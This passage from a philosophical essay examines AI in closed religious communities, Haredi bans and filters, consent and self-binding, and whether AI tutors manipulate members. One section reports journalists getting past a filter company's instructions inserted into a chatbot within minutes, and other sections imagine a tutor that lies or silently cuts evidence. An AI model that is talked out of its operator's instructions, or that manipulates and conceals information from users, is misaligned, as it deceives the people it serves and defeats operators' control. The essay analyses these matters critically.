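The church was recruiting strangers, though, while an enclave mostly works on people born into it. A recruit had grown up elsewhere and usually had a family, and perhaps a job or a college place, to go back to. Staying meant giving up that life, whereas a girl in the homeschool congregation already has her life there and would have to give it up if she left. We can therefore infer little from Barker's recruits about how many children of an enclave would leave. Their cases do suggest that intense persuasion rarely holds adults who have somewhere else to go, so an enclave that relied on a persuasive counsellor and left its members' outside ties alone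 might lose many of them.

### Ultra-Orthodox communities and AI

Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews have long lived beside a society whose media they distrust. Many follow their rabbis' rulings on which devices they may own, and men often study in yeshivas (religious academies) well into adulthood. Some belong to Hasidic movements, which are led by dynasties of rabbis. General-purpose chatbots have now reached these communities without their leaders' permission.

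The leaders had already tried to keep their communities off the internet. In May 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled the New York Mets' baseball stadium to hear rabbis speak against it. In Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the scholar Ayala Fader recalls that the original goal was a total ban, and that the leaders settled for filtering once they saw that a ban was impossible. Companies then sold "kosher" devices, which filter the internet or have no browser. In Israel, the share of Haredi Jews who used the internet more than doubled between 2008 and 2021, to about two thirds, though young people's access remained limited (Wrobel 2021, *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008*).

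Many ultra-Orthodox internet users want the filters, as their rabbis do. A survey in the Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) found that the vast majority of users with a filtered connection had no interest in unlocking what it blocked. Some may have given the answer they thought a good Haredi should give, but about half of the people with filters used Net Free, the company with the strictest software, when they could have chosen a less strict one.

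The rabbis again began with bans when AI arrived. In 2023, seventeen rabbis in New York, most of them from the Skver Hasidic movement, signed a proclamation saying that AI "enables abomination, heresy and treachery without limits", as Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'* reports. JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* describes the ban as a blanket one that singled out OpenAI and warned of the dangers of an unfiltered internet.

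On 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey. They planned a communal fast, to be followed by a ban on AI texting or a campaign for phones that block it. People whose kosher phones had no browser could already exchange text messages with a chatbot. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend*, cites a Haredi news site's account of what appears to be the same meeting, which says that the rabbis were reacting to the publication of several phone numbers. Anyone could use these numbers to question an AI system from any phone, without internet access.

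The Gur movement followed in February, when its senior rabbis called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" in a letter, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Gur forbids free conversation with AI, even for people who need it to earn a living, but the article also reports a "working method" that permits tightly controlled use of selected tools.

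Keene reports that the Lakewood rabbis worried mainly that people who get used to hearing what they want from a chatbot may become unable to cope with friction at home. They also objected to the answers people might get about sex or heresy. They held that commentary on the Torah has to come from a Jew, who has a soul, and that its value comes partly from the work of studying. One leader said he wanted his followers to open the book and come up with a question themselves, not get a commentary for the Sabbath meal at the push of a button.

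An AI tutor that taught doctrine without error would not answer these objections. Unlike the homeschool congregation's pastor, these rabbis would probably not ask an AI system for a plan. The premise that AI could bring an enclave's retention close to 100% holds only if the community is willing to raise its children with machines, and some of the most closed communities may be among the least willing.

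### What happens behind the filters

The rabbis' followers use AI whatever the rabbis have decided. Spiriton, writing for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, describes a computer centre in Bnei Brak for ultra-Orthodox residents who have no computer at home. The centre's filter used to allow only email and government websites. The filter company now allows some AI systems too, and says on its website that it controls them by inserting filtering instructions into the AI itself.

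Shomrim's reporters posed as yeshiva students and got past the instructions in a few minutes. The AI told a student who thought he was attracted to men that many people go through similar experiences. It described the harm conversion therapy can do and told him how to contact support groups. In another conversation, it explained theologies that deny a supreme being. It encouraged a student who felt guilty about avoiding military service to enlist, and gave him contact details.

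The reporters were trying to defeat the filter, so their test shows that a determined user can do it, but not how often ordinary users do. It also shows why a rabbi might see a chatbot as a rival, since this one took a side in Israel's bitter dispute over whether Haredi men should serve in the army. The critic of the homeschool scenario considered the assistant honest, but a Haredi father could think that someone in California was using it to convert his son.

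An outside chatbot had roughly the effect the critic predicted on Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a very insular Hasidic community about a year before Spiriton interviewed her. She was raised to believe that everyone outside was monstrous, including the organisations that help people leave, and she did not dare to contact those organisations until a year after she left. She began by asking an AI system about everyday matters and gradually moved on to more personal ones. It helped her think about jobs and how to tell her parents. She had had internet access before, but said it was not the same.

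Malki was already thinking of leaving when she started using AI, so it seems to have helped her act on her doubts more than it caused them. A filter that hid every challenge to the faith but allowed friendly conversation about careers and difficult parents might therefore not have stopped her from leaving.

Members' need to earn a living limits how strictly a community can filter AI. David, a 32-year-old from a strict community, told Spiriton that almost everyone there consults ChatGPT, mostly through a filter, and that several of his friends had switched off the stricter filters because they interfered with their jobs. Online selling suits Haredi families especially well, since men can trade anonymously and women can work from home. Keene found Haredi leaders who accept that AI will become unavoidable in that business. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous conversation would also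 block a good deal of paid work, so filtering companies that imposed one would risk losing customers.

AI can also weaken rabbis' authority over people who are not thinking of leaving. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who rules on questions of religious law, told Spiriton that a chatbot lists every opinion and people then do whatever is easiest. He never mentions opposing views in his own rulings. He also described a man whose wife had not spoken to him for four months because, the man believed, she was confiding in an AI system.

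At present, AI seems to be opening these communities to the outside world more than closing them off. The evidence is mostly journalism, and none of it includes a count of how many people have left. A community can also have a lot of contact with the outside world without losing many members. Haredi communities in Israel, for example, have survived even though two thirds of Haredi Israelis were online by 2021.

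### Why that could change

The Bnei Brak filter failed because it was a set of instructions added to a model that other people had built. A user who keeps talking to such a model can get it to ignore its instructions. The company could instead have a second AI system check every answer before the user saw it. The user would never converse with that system, so they would have fewer chances to manipulate it. A community could also train a model on its own texts. Chuta's complaint about the list of opinions would then no longer apply, because the designers could have the model give one ruling, as he does.

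Some people already seem willing to learn from an AI that looks like a rabbi. A "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg" gave Torah lessons online and sold digital guides until it emerged earlier in 2026 that he was an AI creation. His makers are still unknown, which ought to worry a community thinking of building its own AI rabbi. An outsider's chatbot can also teach in a rabbi's voice, and a child may not be able to tell it from the approved one even if its teaching is slightly different.

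The pressure from work could also disappear. David's friends gave up the strict filters because they needed to earn a living. With the guaranteed income of the homeschool scenario, they could put the filters back and lose little. The rabbis who now tolerate AI for business but forbid it for conversation would no longer need to make that exception.

Outside systems will also improve and keep opening new routes into these communities. After 2012, Haredi communities spent more than a decade building phones that could not reach the internet, but members could get around the restriction with a handful of telephone numbers. Filters would have to keep up with every such route, because a curious member needs only one. Better filters would help most in a community that had no need to trade with outsiders and no religious objection to letting a machine teach its children. The homeschool congregation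 fits that description better than Skver or Gur does.

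## Whether adults can consent to having their values fixed

The case for an enclave is strongest when an adult asks for it. Suppose Ruth joined the pastor's congregation at thirty and is now forty. She has read the geologists and the atheists and still believes. She thinks her faith is the best thing in her life, and she has watched friends lose theirs without seeming to decide to. The pastor tells her the AI system has forecast that members who don't use AI to defend their faith will lose it. She asks for the filters, the monitoring and the evening counsellor for the rest of her life. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her. If adults may take lifelong vows in a monastery, it is hard to see why she may not make this choice.

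But Ruth also needs to know why the other members will lose their faith, which the pastor's forecast leaves out. Media built to hold their attention might wear them down, or they might meet good evidence against what the congregation teaches. The filters would protect Ruth's judgment from that kind of media, but if the cause is good evidence, they would keep her from using her judgment to test her beliefs. An informed person would want to know which she was agreeing to, and a full answer would contain the arguments that the filters are meant to keep out. The AI system could give her an outline, for instance that she would probably come to think the Earth is old because of how radioactive elements decay. Ruth has already heard that argument and might still choose the filters. But nobody can outline arguments that people have yet to think of, and those may matter most over a long life.

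### Agreeing and merely staying

Ruth explicitly asked for the arrangement. In John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), only such express consent makes someone a full member of a political society. A person who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads consents tacitly. He must obey its laws while he enjoys these benefits and may go elsewhere once he gives them up, but living quietly under the government's protection does not make him a member.

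Locke also thought that anyone who expressly agrees to join a commonwealth must remain its subject for ever, unless it dissolves or expels him. No enclave could ask Ruth for a stronger commitment. But Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, so even on his view her promise would not bind anyone born into the community.

The elders might say that everyone else has agreed by staying. The best-known reply is Hume's argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying when he would drown if he jumped off.

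Hume's other condition is that staying can express consent only if the person thinks she has a choice. A neighbour of Ruth's may believe that God assigned her to the congregation at birth. She doesn't think she has a choice, so her staying is no sign of consent, however easily she could leave. Hume's truest example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Ruth is like that foreigner because she came from outside and knew the rules.

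Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but so rare that there had to be others. He therefore did not conclude that governments without consent are illegitimate. The elders could likewise defend their community as a good place to live, whether or not anyone had agreed to it, but they could then no longer rely on the claim that membership is voluntary.

### Joining out of fear

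Even explicit consent means little if the person had no acceptable alternative. Suppose Daniel, who doesn't much like the congregation's doctrine, signs the same agreement as Ruth because he believes that manipulative AI systems outside the community would otherwise take everything he owns.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*). The standard of acceptability is objective. Her example of an unacceptable alternative is having to go without basic needs such as food, water and shelter (Bornschein 2022, *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*).

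*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two examples that Olsaretti uses to separate voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that nobody can cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is content there and would stay even without the fence.

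If Daniel is right about the outside world, he is in Daisy's position. If he is wrong, he is more like the bank manager in one of Colburn's examples, who opens the safe because she believes a robber's empty gun is loaded. She had an acceptable alternative but did not know it, so she too acted non-voluntarily. Colburn thinks this holds even when the person could have found out the truth earlier. So a community that exaggerates the dangers outside makes its recruits' choices less voluntary, even if they sign an agreement. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti (2008) treats voluntariness as a condition of holding people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices, so the elders could not fairly hold Daniel to his agreement.

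Under this test, the elders could still hold Ruth to her agreement, because she would have joined even if the outside world had been safe, so the danger was not her reason. But the two signatures look the same, and the elders would have to know a good deal about both people to tell the difference.

Colburn argues that only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare she treats as her own, can make a choice non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because anything else would be wrong still acts voluntarily. (Olsaretti gives more weight to the moral character of the options.) On Colburn's account, a woman who joins because she believes God commands it also joins voluntarily. But a woman who joins to escape eternal torment in hell seems not to, because torment is clearly a serious harm and she could be mistaken only about whether it awaits her. This is an awkward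 result, since it would make many ordinary religious conversions non-voluntary.

Colburn's treatment of long-term choices weakens this result a little. A man who gives up heavy drinking because it would eventually kill him does so voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. By the same reasoning, someone who joins a community because years outside it would slowly erode her faith joins voluntarily, but someone who joins because she fears dying unsaved tonight perhaps does not.

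The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, complains that in Olsaretti's scheme people are forced without anyone forcing them. The congregation did not make the outside world dangerous, and it seems perverse to blame it for taking in frightened people. In an exchange Bornschein reports, Gordon Barnes imagines a guide who lets a lost traveller follow him out of the desert. The traveller has no alternative, yet the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti agrees, but says it would be unjust if the guide first made the traveller sign a contract to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages.

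A congregation that protected Daniel from swindlers and let him believe what he liked would resemble the first guide. If it protected him only on condition that he also accept a guard against religious doubt, it would resemble the second. Bornschein is not convinced that even the second guide forces anyone, because the traveller's real trouble is being lost. A government could make the dispute less pressing by ensuring that anyone can get protection from swindlers without accepting a doctrine. People who still joined the congregation would then have a reason other than needing that protection.

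### Ulysses and the young Russian

Ruth also wants the community to hold her to her faith if she wavers. This is *self-binding*, which means deliberately restricting one's own later choices or changes of mind. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be untied.

In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his book on the subject, the political theorist Jon Elster lists the main ways of doing this. People remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Ulysses used the first method and struggled against it. Ruth's filters use the last, so if they work, she won't struggle because she won't know about the options they hide.

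In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is fairly easy in Homer, because the Sirens' song overwhelms Ulysses' judgment only until the ship has passed, and he will then be glad that the ropes held. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) gives a similar example. If I make you promise never to give me a cigarette, my begging for one does not release you, because addiction clouds my judgment. But Parfit says most of us believe that people whose judgment is unclouded can always waive a promise made to them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) adds the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

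Whether Ruth's counsellor may refuse to release her therefore depends on whether her doubt comes from clouded judgment, like that of a sailor who hears the Sirens. It might if she suddenly lost her faith in the week after a child's death, but not if she reached her conclusion over ten years of reading and prayer. If the elders treat doubt itself as proof of clouded judgment, no change of mind could release her.

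Parfit also describes a harder case, in which nobody's judgment is impaired. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

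Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly regard herself as still committed. On his view, a person's survival over time consists in physical continuity and in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits, and these connections can weaken. The young man she loved may in a sense be gone, and if so, he can't release her, just as a dead man couldn't. Other writers are more cautious about dividing a person into separate selves. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the economist Thomas Schelling says that someone who can't get up when the alarm goes off behaves as if two selves took turns in command, but he won't say whether there really are two.

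Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's premises for the sake of argument and finds that they don't support the wife. If one self cannot bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away what the middle-aged man would inherit. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, perhaps so much that she is no longer the self who promised. The husband still has many of his old memories and traits, so he keeps some of the young man's right to release her.

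An AI system that did not change over the years could take the wife's place, which would answer Beck's second objection. His first would be harder to answer. If losing her faith would make Ruth a different person, then at forty she has no right to decide what that other person may think. If she would still be the same person at seventy, she can release herself. Either way, Ruth at forty has no right to have the counsellor hold a clear-headed woman to a faith she has given up.

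The elders can reply that if Ruth's filters work, the woman who would have asked for release will never exist. Ruth will have the same ideals at seventy as she had at forty, so the counsellor will never have to refuse her anything. The Russian could not give this reply, because his document gave away some land but left his mind free to change.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

That reply would not have satisfied John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he explains why the law should refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. We normally leave people alone in their own affairs because a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chose is desirable to him, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. His remaining a slave is then no evidence that the life suits him, so the reason for leaving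 him alone no longer applies. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon quotes, concludes from this that the law should preserve a person's liberty to make future choices.

Unlike a slave, Ruth can travel, spend her money and marry whom she likes. But Mill's argument depends on what we can infer from a person's staying, and in that respect she may be worse off than a slave. Even Ruth herself can't learn much from her contentment if the filters would have produced it anyway, whereas a slave usually knows that he wants to leave.

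Ruth's defenders can appeal to *Mill versus paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), which separates freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, while autonomy is the right to make one's own voluntary choices in matters that concern oneself and to take responsibility for the results. A law that stopped Ruth from binding herself might leave her more options later, but it would take away a decision that was hers to make. Joel Feinberg similarly opposed criminal laws meant to protect people from harms they bring on themselves by sufficiently voluntary choices, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*.

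On this view, Ruth exercises her freedom when she keeps a promise to herself. A woman who reconsiders her marriage every morning is not obviously freer than one who decided at her wedding to stay married, and the woman who keeps reconsidering may never have a life that takes fifty years to build.

This is a good defence of keeping promises, but it only partly covers what Ruth has asked for. A faithful wife chooses to keep her promise each time she is tempted to break it. If a filter removed every temptation, she would have made only one decision. Also, someone who makes a promise to herself is entitled to waive it. Ruth can get a firmer commitment only by giving someone else the power to refuse her, and Mill's argument is an objection to that power more than to her own resolve.

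Mill thought that agreements should generally be kept, and that people who lead others to rely on them take on obligations. But apart from contracts about money, he could think of hardly any that people should never be free to withdraw from. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the law should enforce agreements about personal relations or services only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by saying so.

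Courts gave people substantial protection from slavery contracts by refusing to enforce them, because owners usually needed officials to bring back runaways. An AI filter works without a court, so to give Ruth the same protection, the law would have to let her have the filter switched off, whatever she had signed.

### How long, and who holds the key

Few people would object if Ruth used the filters for the forty days of Lent and could cancel at any time. The objections grow as the term gets longer and cancelling gets harder.

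But if she can cancel instantly, the arrangement does little to protect her from a decision made on a bad night. Elster's third method, delay, suits her better. Her request to cancel could take effect after three months, which would be long enough to distinguish a considered change of mind from a passing mood. The counsellor would have to avoid the subject during that time, or she would spend it arguing with a system that may be more persuasive than a champion debater.

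A right to cancel is also of little use to someone who never comes across a reason to use it. Humboldt's time limit deals with this, because the agreement ends unless Ruth renews it. The filters could go off every ten years, and she could live without them for a few months before deciding whether to turn them back on.

The longer a member lives, the more likely the enclave would be to lose him under this arrangement. Suppose a founder lives for a thousand years and has only a 1% chance of declining to renew each time the filters go off. He faces a hundred such decisions, and the chance that he renews every time is about 37%. To be nearly certain of keeping his faith, he would have to give up the renewals, and his staying would then be much weaker evidence that the life still suits him.

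The original promise may also become less binding over a thousand years. Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as the psychological connections between the earlier and later person weaken. Filters could preserve the founder's doctrine, but by the year 3000 he might remember almost nothing of the man who chose them. He would still agree with that man about God, which is a real connection, but it seems a weak reason to refuse him if he ever asked to be released.

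It also matters who can refuse a later request to undo the commitment. The Russian's wife knew him well enough to judge whether he had grown cynical or wise, and a friend outside the congregation could do the same for Ruth. The elders know her too, but they want her to stay. An AI system need not share that interest, but if it only followed the instructions she gave at forty, it would refuse her at seventy however good her reasons were.

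Founders usually bind other people as well as themselves. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as acts of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Members who arrive later may know only that something is missing, even if the pastor knows exactly what the filters remove.

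If the founders also stop dying, later members may never get to choose the rules themselves. Hume said that if human generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms do, each could choose its own government. Because human generations overlap, the young have to fit into institutions their elders made. In a community with thousand-year-old founders, every new generation would grow up under the people who wrote the rules.

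### Monitoring that members agree to

Some churches already encourage a mild form of self-binding. A man who wants to give up pornography installs "accountability" software, such as Covenant Eyes, which monitors his screen and sends reports to a person he chooses, often a friend or church leader. He has expressly consented, and he can remove the software. His situation is quite similar to that of Ulysses, since he later regrets what he does when tempted.

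He may still have been under a good deal of pressure. Suppose a pastor recommends the software to a group of ten men and nine of them install it. The tenth may just dislike being watched, but the others will wonder what he is hiding. Each man who agrees makes it more embarrassing for the next to refuse, without anyone making a threat. If the tenth man gives in, his agreement would probably be voluntary on Olsaretti's test, because embarrassment in front of one's church is much less serious than hunger. Her threshold would identify desperate people but miss most social pressure. If we lowered it enough to count his agreement as involuntary, many ordinary agreements between friends and relatives would be involuntary too.

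A church could relieve most of this pressure without banning the software. Members could pick partners with no authority over them, and leaders could avoid finding out who used it.

That would be much harder if the software looked for religious doubt. The man who relapses at midnight still agrees with the purpose of the monitoring the next morning, but a man who has come to doubt his faith may not. He also can't withdraw discreetly, because switching off the software would itself make others suspect him of doubt.

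### What people would choose on reflection

Optimists about the homeschool scenario expect that anyone who weighed all the arguments would stop choosing as Ruth did and end up with something like secular liberalism, or at least an open mind. Philosophers call the result of such thinking *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting their particular beliefs and general principles until they fit together.

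The reply is that these optimists are generalising from themselves. They have organised their lives around following arguments and assume everyone would do the same given the chance. Many believers reject that way of thinking outright, especially when they can see it would lead them to views they now find horrifying.

The limited evidence fits the reply slightly better. The conspiracy believers who talked with an AI system kept most of their belief, and many ultra-Orthodox internet users want their filters. But the optimists have in mind people who have spent years considering every argument, and neither group had done that.

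Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle the matter by itself, because people can reach it by giving up principles as well as beliefs. Ruth could keep her faith and drop the rule that she should believe whatever a wiser version of herself would believe. She also has reasonable grounds to distrust that rule, because false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. She may be unable to tell whether an AI system has made her wiser or merely persuaded her, so she may sensibly refuse the conversation.

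However, that reason justifies only a filter against persuasive machines, not one that also removes old geology books and letters from a sceptical cousin. If Ruth wants those removed too, she is protecting herself from more than manipulation.

Even if the optimists are right that Ruth would refuse the arrangement after enough thought, she has agreed to it, and overriding her because a wiser Ruth would refuse is close to the paternalism that Feinberg opposed. Their prediction is a better argument for keeping the arrangement reversible than for overriding her. If there is a fair chance that a wiser Ruth would want to leave, Ruth at forty has reason to let her. Otherwise, having to renew it every ten years would seem only to inconvenience her.

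Ruth could answer that the renewals might make her lose everything, because each one would expose her to the influence she joined to avoid. If she eventually declined to renew, she could say now, it might be because she had been deceived rather than because she had become wiser. We can't judge whether she is right about that without knowing whether her faith is true, and a pluralist order is supposed to work without deciding such questions.

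## Whether approval counts when AI has shaped it

Nobody who grew up in the congregation ever agreed to join it, so for them the elders would have to rely on endorsement instead of consent. They could point out that every member, asked in private, says she would not want any other life. But if AI tutors and counsellors produced this approval, it is unclear whether even sincere answers are evidence of what the members want, or only of how effective the AI is.

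Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they widely agree that brainwashing threatens autonomy but disagree about why. The disagreement hardly matters for brainwashing itself, though it matters more for an affectionate tutor who never forces anyone to believe anything.

### Ann, Beth and Clare

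The philosopher Alfred Mele compares two professors, Ann and Beth. Ann spends most of her waking hours on philosophy and loves it, and she came to these priorities by herself. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Her dean then hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight, which makes her as devoted to philosophy as Ann is.

Now suppose that Ann, Beth and Clare all value the pastor's congregation. Ann came to love it after years of reading and argument. Beth loved other things until the elders had her values replaced while she slept. Clare grew up in the congregation with an AI tutor that chose her books, answered her questions and changed the next day's lesson whenever it noticed a doubt. At thirty, all three would give the same answers to any question about what matters to them.

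On Harry Frankfurt's theory, freedom depends only on how a person's desires fit together. People have desires about what to do, and desires about which of those desires should move them. A woman may want both to pray and to stay in bed, and want the desire to pray to move her. If it does, she acts freely. Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that it makes no difference how she came to have either desire, so Ann, Beth and Clare may be equally free. Frankfurt accepted this. In a passage Cyr quotes, he says that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and that the person is then morally responsible for the choices that character leads to.

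Cyr also retells a more violent version of Mele's example. Beth worked for years to become an unusually sweet person. One night psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who trained himself to enjoy cruelty without guilt. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, thinks it over, fully approves of the desire, and kills him. Many people cannot believe that she killed him freely.

Frankfurt's theory gives an especially awkward result when applied to an enclave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later proposed that people stand behind their motives if they are satisfied with them, that is, if they feel no "restlessness or resistance". A counsellor that soothed Clare's doubts every evening would remove that restlessness, and the better it did this, the more clearly her devotion would count as her own by Frankfurt's standard.

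In Frankfurt's original paper, a person's will is free only if she could have let a different desire move her. Clare might fail this condition if the counsellor stepped in whenever she felt drawn to the outside world. But theories that require only inner harmony allow people to be autonomous even when they can't resist a desire. On such a theory, an addict who doesn't object to her addiction can be autonomous, and so can Clare, who doesn't object to her counsellor.

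John Christman adds a condition about how a desire was formed. Roughly, the desire is a person's own if she would not reject that process once she knew about it and could think about it clearly, without deceiving herself. Ann easily meets this condition. Beth would have been appalled the day before, though the woman who wakes up may thank the elders for saving her soul. Clare may be grateful too. When she learns that her tutor cut the dates out of an article about dinosaurs, she says she would do the same for her own daughter.

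But the tutor may have taught her to think so. It could have given her dozens of stories in which wise guardians hide dangerous books from children, who later thank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if someone has manipulated a person's desires, her judgments about those desires may be just as tainted. Checking those judgments against further judgments starts an infinite regress. Christman tries to stop it by requiring that the reflection itself be free of distorting influences. We then need to know which influences distort reflection, and that is much the same question we were asking about Clare.

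The tutor's records could help a little. Ann can't reconstruct why she trusted a teacher at fifteen, but an AI tutor can log every lesson and what it cut, so Clare could examine her upbringing in more detail than anyone has before. Cyr argues that it would be too demanding to make people's freedom depend on knowing where their values came from, since ordinary people don't know. So Clare doesn't need to have read the log to be autonomous. But if the elders wouldn't let her read it, they probably expect her to object to something in it.

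Mele himself thinks Beth lacks autonomy because she did not acquire her new values through her own thinking. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the relevant abilities as critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. The elders bypassed all of them when they changed Beth in her sleep. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. This might cover Ruth, who asked for her filters at forty, but not Clare.

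It is hard to tell whether the tutor bypassed Clare's abilities. At four she had very few to bypass, and every child picks up first values this way. At fifteen she could assess an argument, and the tutor gave her arguments and answered her replies, but its filter determined what she could reason about. Beth's case is clear on Mele's account because the change was sudden and she was already an adult with other values, whereas Clare never had other values for the tutor to replace.

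Speed alone seems unlikely to make the difference. The result would have been the same if the elders had taken a year, or twenty years, to change Beth. A slow change normally matters because it gives a person time to notice and object. But Clare's tutor watched for objections and answered them before she had fully formed them, so the twenty-six years may not have helped her much.

### Wanting only what is available

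In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts to fit the available options without the person noticing or intending it. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from learning. An adaptive preference tends to switch back when the options change, whereas someone who moves to the country and learns to dislike it will usually go on disliking it after leaving.

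A man who doubts the congregation's teaching, sees no way out and gradually decides that life outside would bore him is much like the fox. Clare is different because nobody ever showed her a life outside that she might want. The idea therefore fits people who have given up a wish to leave better than it fits people who never had one.

It also covers too much, since it includes most people who once wanted to be astronauts and gave up the wish, and nobody thinks they need help. In *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader narrows the idea to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that he or she would probably change in better ones. A standard example is a woman who eats less than the men in her family and thinks this is right. Khader denies that such a woman must lack autonomy.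 The same woman may bargain shrewdly over her daughter's schooling, so outsiders who want to help should deliberate with her instead of deciding for her.

Clare's devotion probably isn't the troubling kind of adaptive preference on Khader's definition, because she is healthy, educated and loved. A critic could reply that nobody flourishes without being able to question her beliefs. But many religious people would reject that account of flourishing, and the critic would be condemning Clare's way of life by definition.

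The usual objection to discounting approval that has been shaped is that it lets outsiders dismiss any view they dislike. If a woman says she is content, they can reply that she has been shaped to say so. In *Oppression by Choice*, Cudd (1994) raises a related objection to explanations based on "false consciousness", the theory that oppressed people have been fooled into accepting their situation. She thinks these explanations are part of the truth, but that on their own they encourage disrespect, because they treat women as mere victims who never made hard choices. She prefers to show that any rational person in the same circumstances would have made the same choice, and that the circumstances were unjust.

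Cudd's method works well for a woman who stays because she would lose her children if she left, since we can see what is wrong without a theory about her mind. The method is less useful for Clare, who isn't comparing staying with any alternative.

The elders could also accuse the geologist of adapting his preferences, by saying he decided heaven was sour because he could not bring himself to believe in it. People on either side should therefore have to say what would count as evidence that a preference was not adaptive. For the man who gave up on leaving, the evidence could be that he still preferred the congregation after he got a real chance to go. If outsiders would treat even that as further proof of the damage, they are no longer taking his own view into account.

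### What counts as manipulation

It might be easier to judge what the tutor did than to judge Clare. If the tutor manipulated her into approving, her approval is poor evidence of her own will. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, though, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several definitions.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A rival definition treats it as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to get someone to hold a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attend too much to something that matters little. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but rejects it. Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are careless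 about whether their method shows the target any good reasons. The same behaviour by an AI tutor or counsellor might count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

| What the AI does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Carelessness about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Clare that everyone who leaves ends up destitute, against the evidence it has | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts the dates from an article and leaves no sign of the cut | Yes | Disputed if the elders sincerely think the dates are false | Yes, if it would cut good and bad evidence alike |
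| Comforts her, truthfully, on the night she begins to doubt | Yes, if she doesn't know about the monitoring | Only if the comfort distracts her from a question that deserves attention | Yes, if it would say whatever kept her in |
| Gives its best arguments and tells her its aim | No | No | No |

Many of the false things an enclave teaches would not be lies, which makes them harder to judge. The pastor believes that the Earth is a few thousand years old. Noggle and Claudia Mills judge trickery by the influencer's own standards, so on their view he isn't manipulating anyone when he teaches this. Others judge it by whether the belief is in fact faulty. An AI tutor complicates the question because it may draw on all of published geology while following the pastor's instructions. The pastor is sincere, but if the tutor counts as the influencer, it is passing on a claim that its own evidence contradicts.

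Omission is a hard case because every teacher leaves things out. A tutor that skipped radiometric dating to save time for algebra would not be manipulating anyone, and a page marked as blocked does not hide the block. The dinosaur article is suspicious because Clare would think it was complete.

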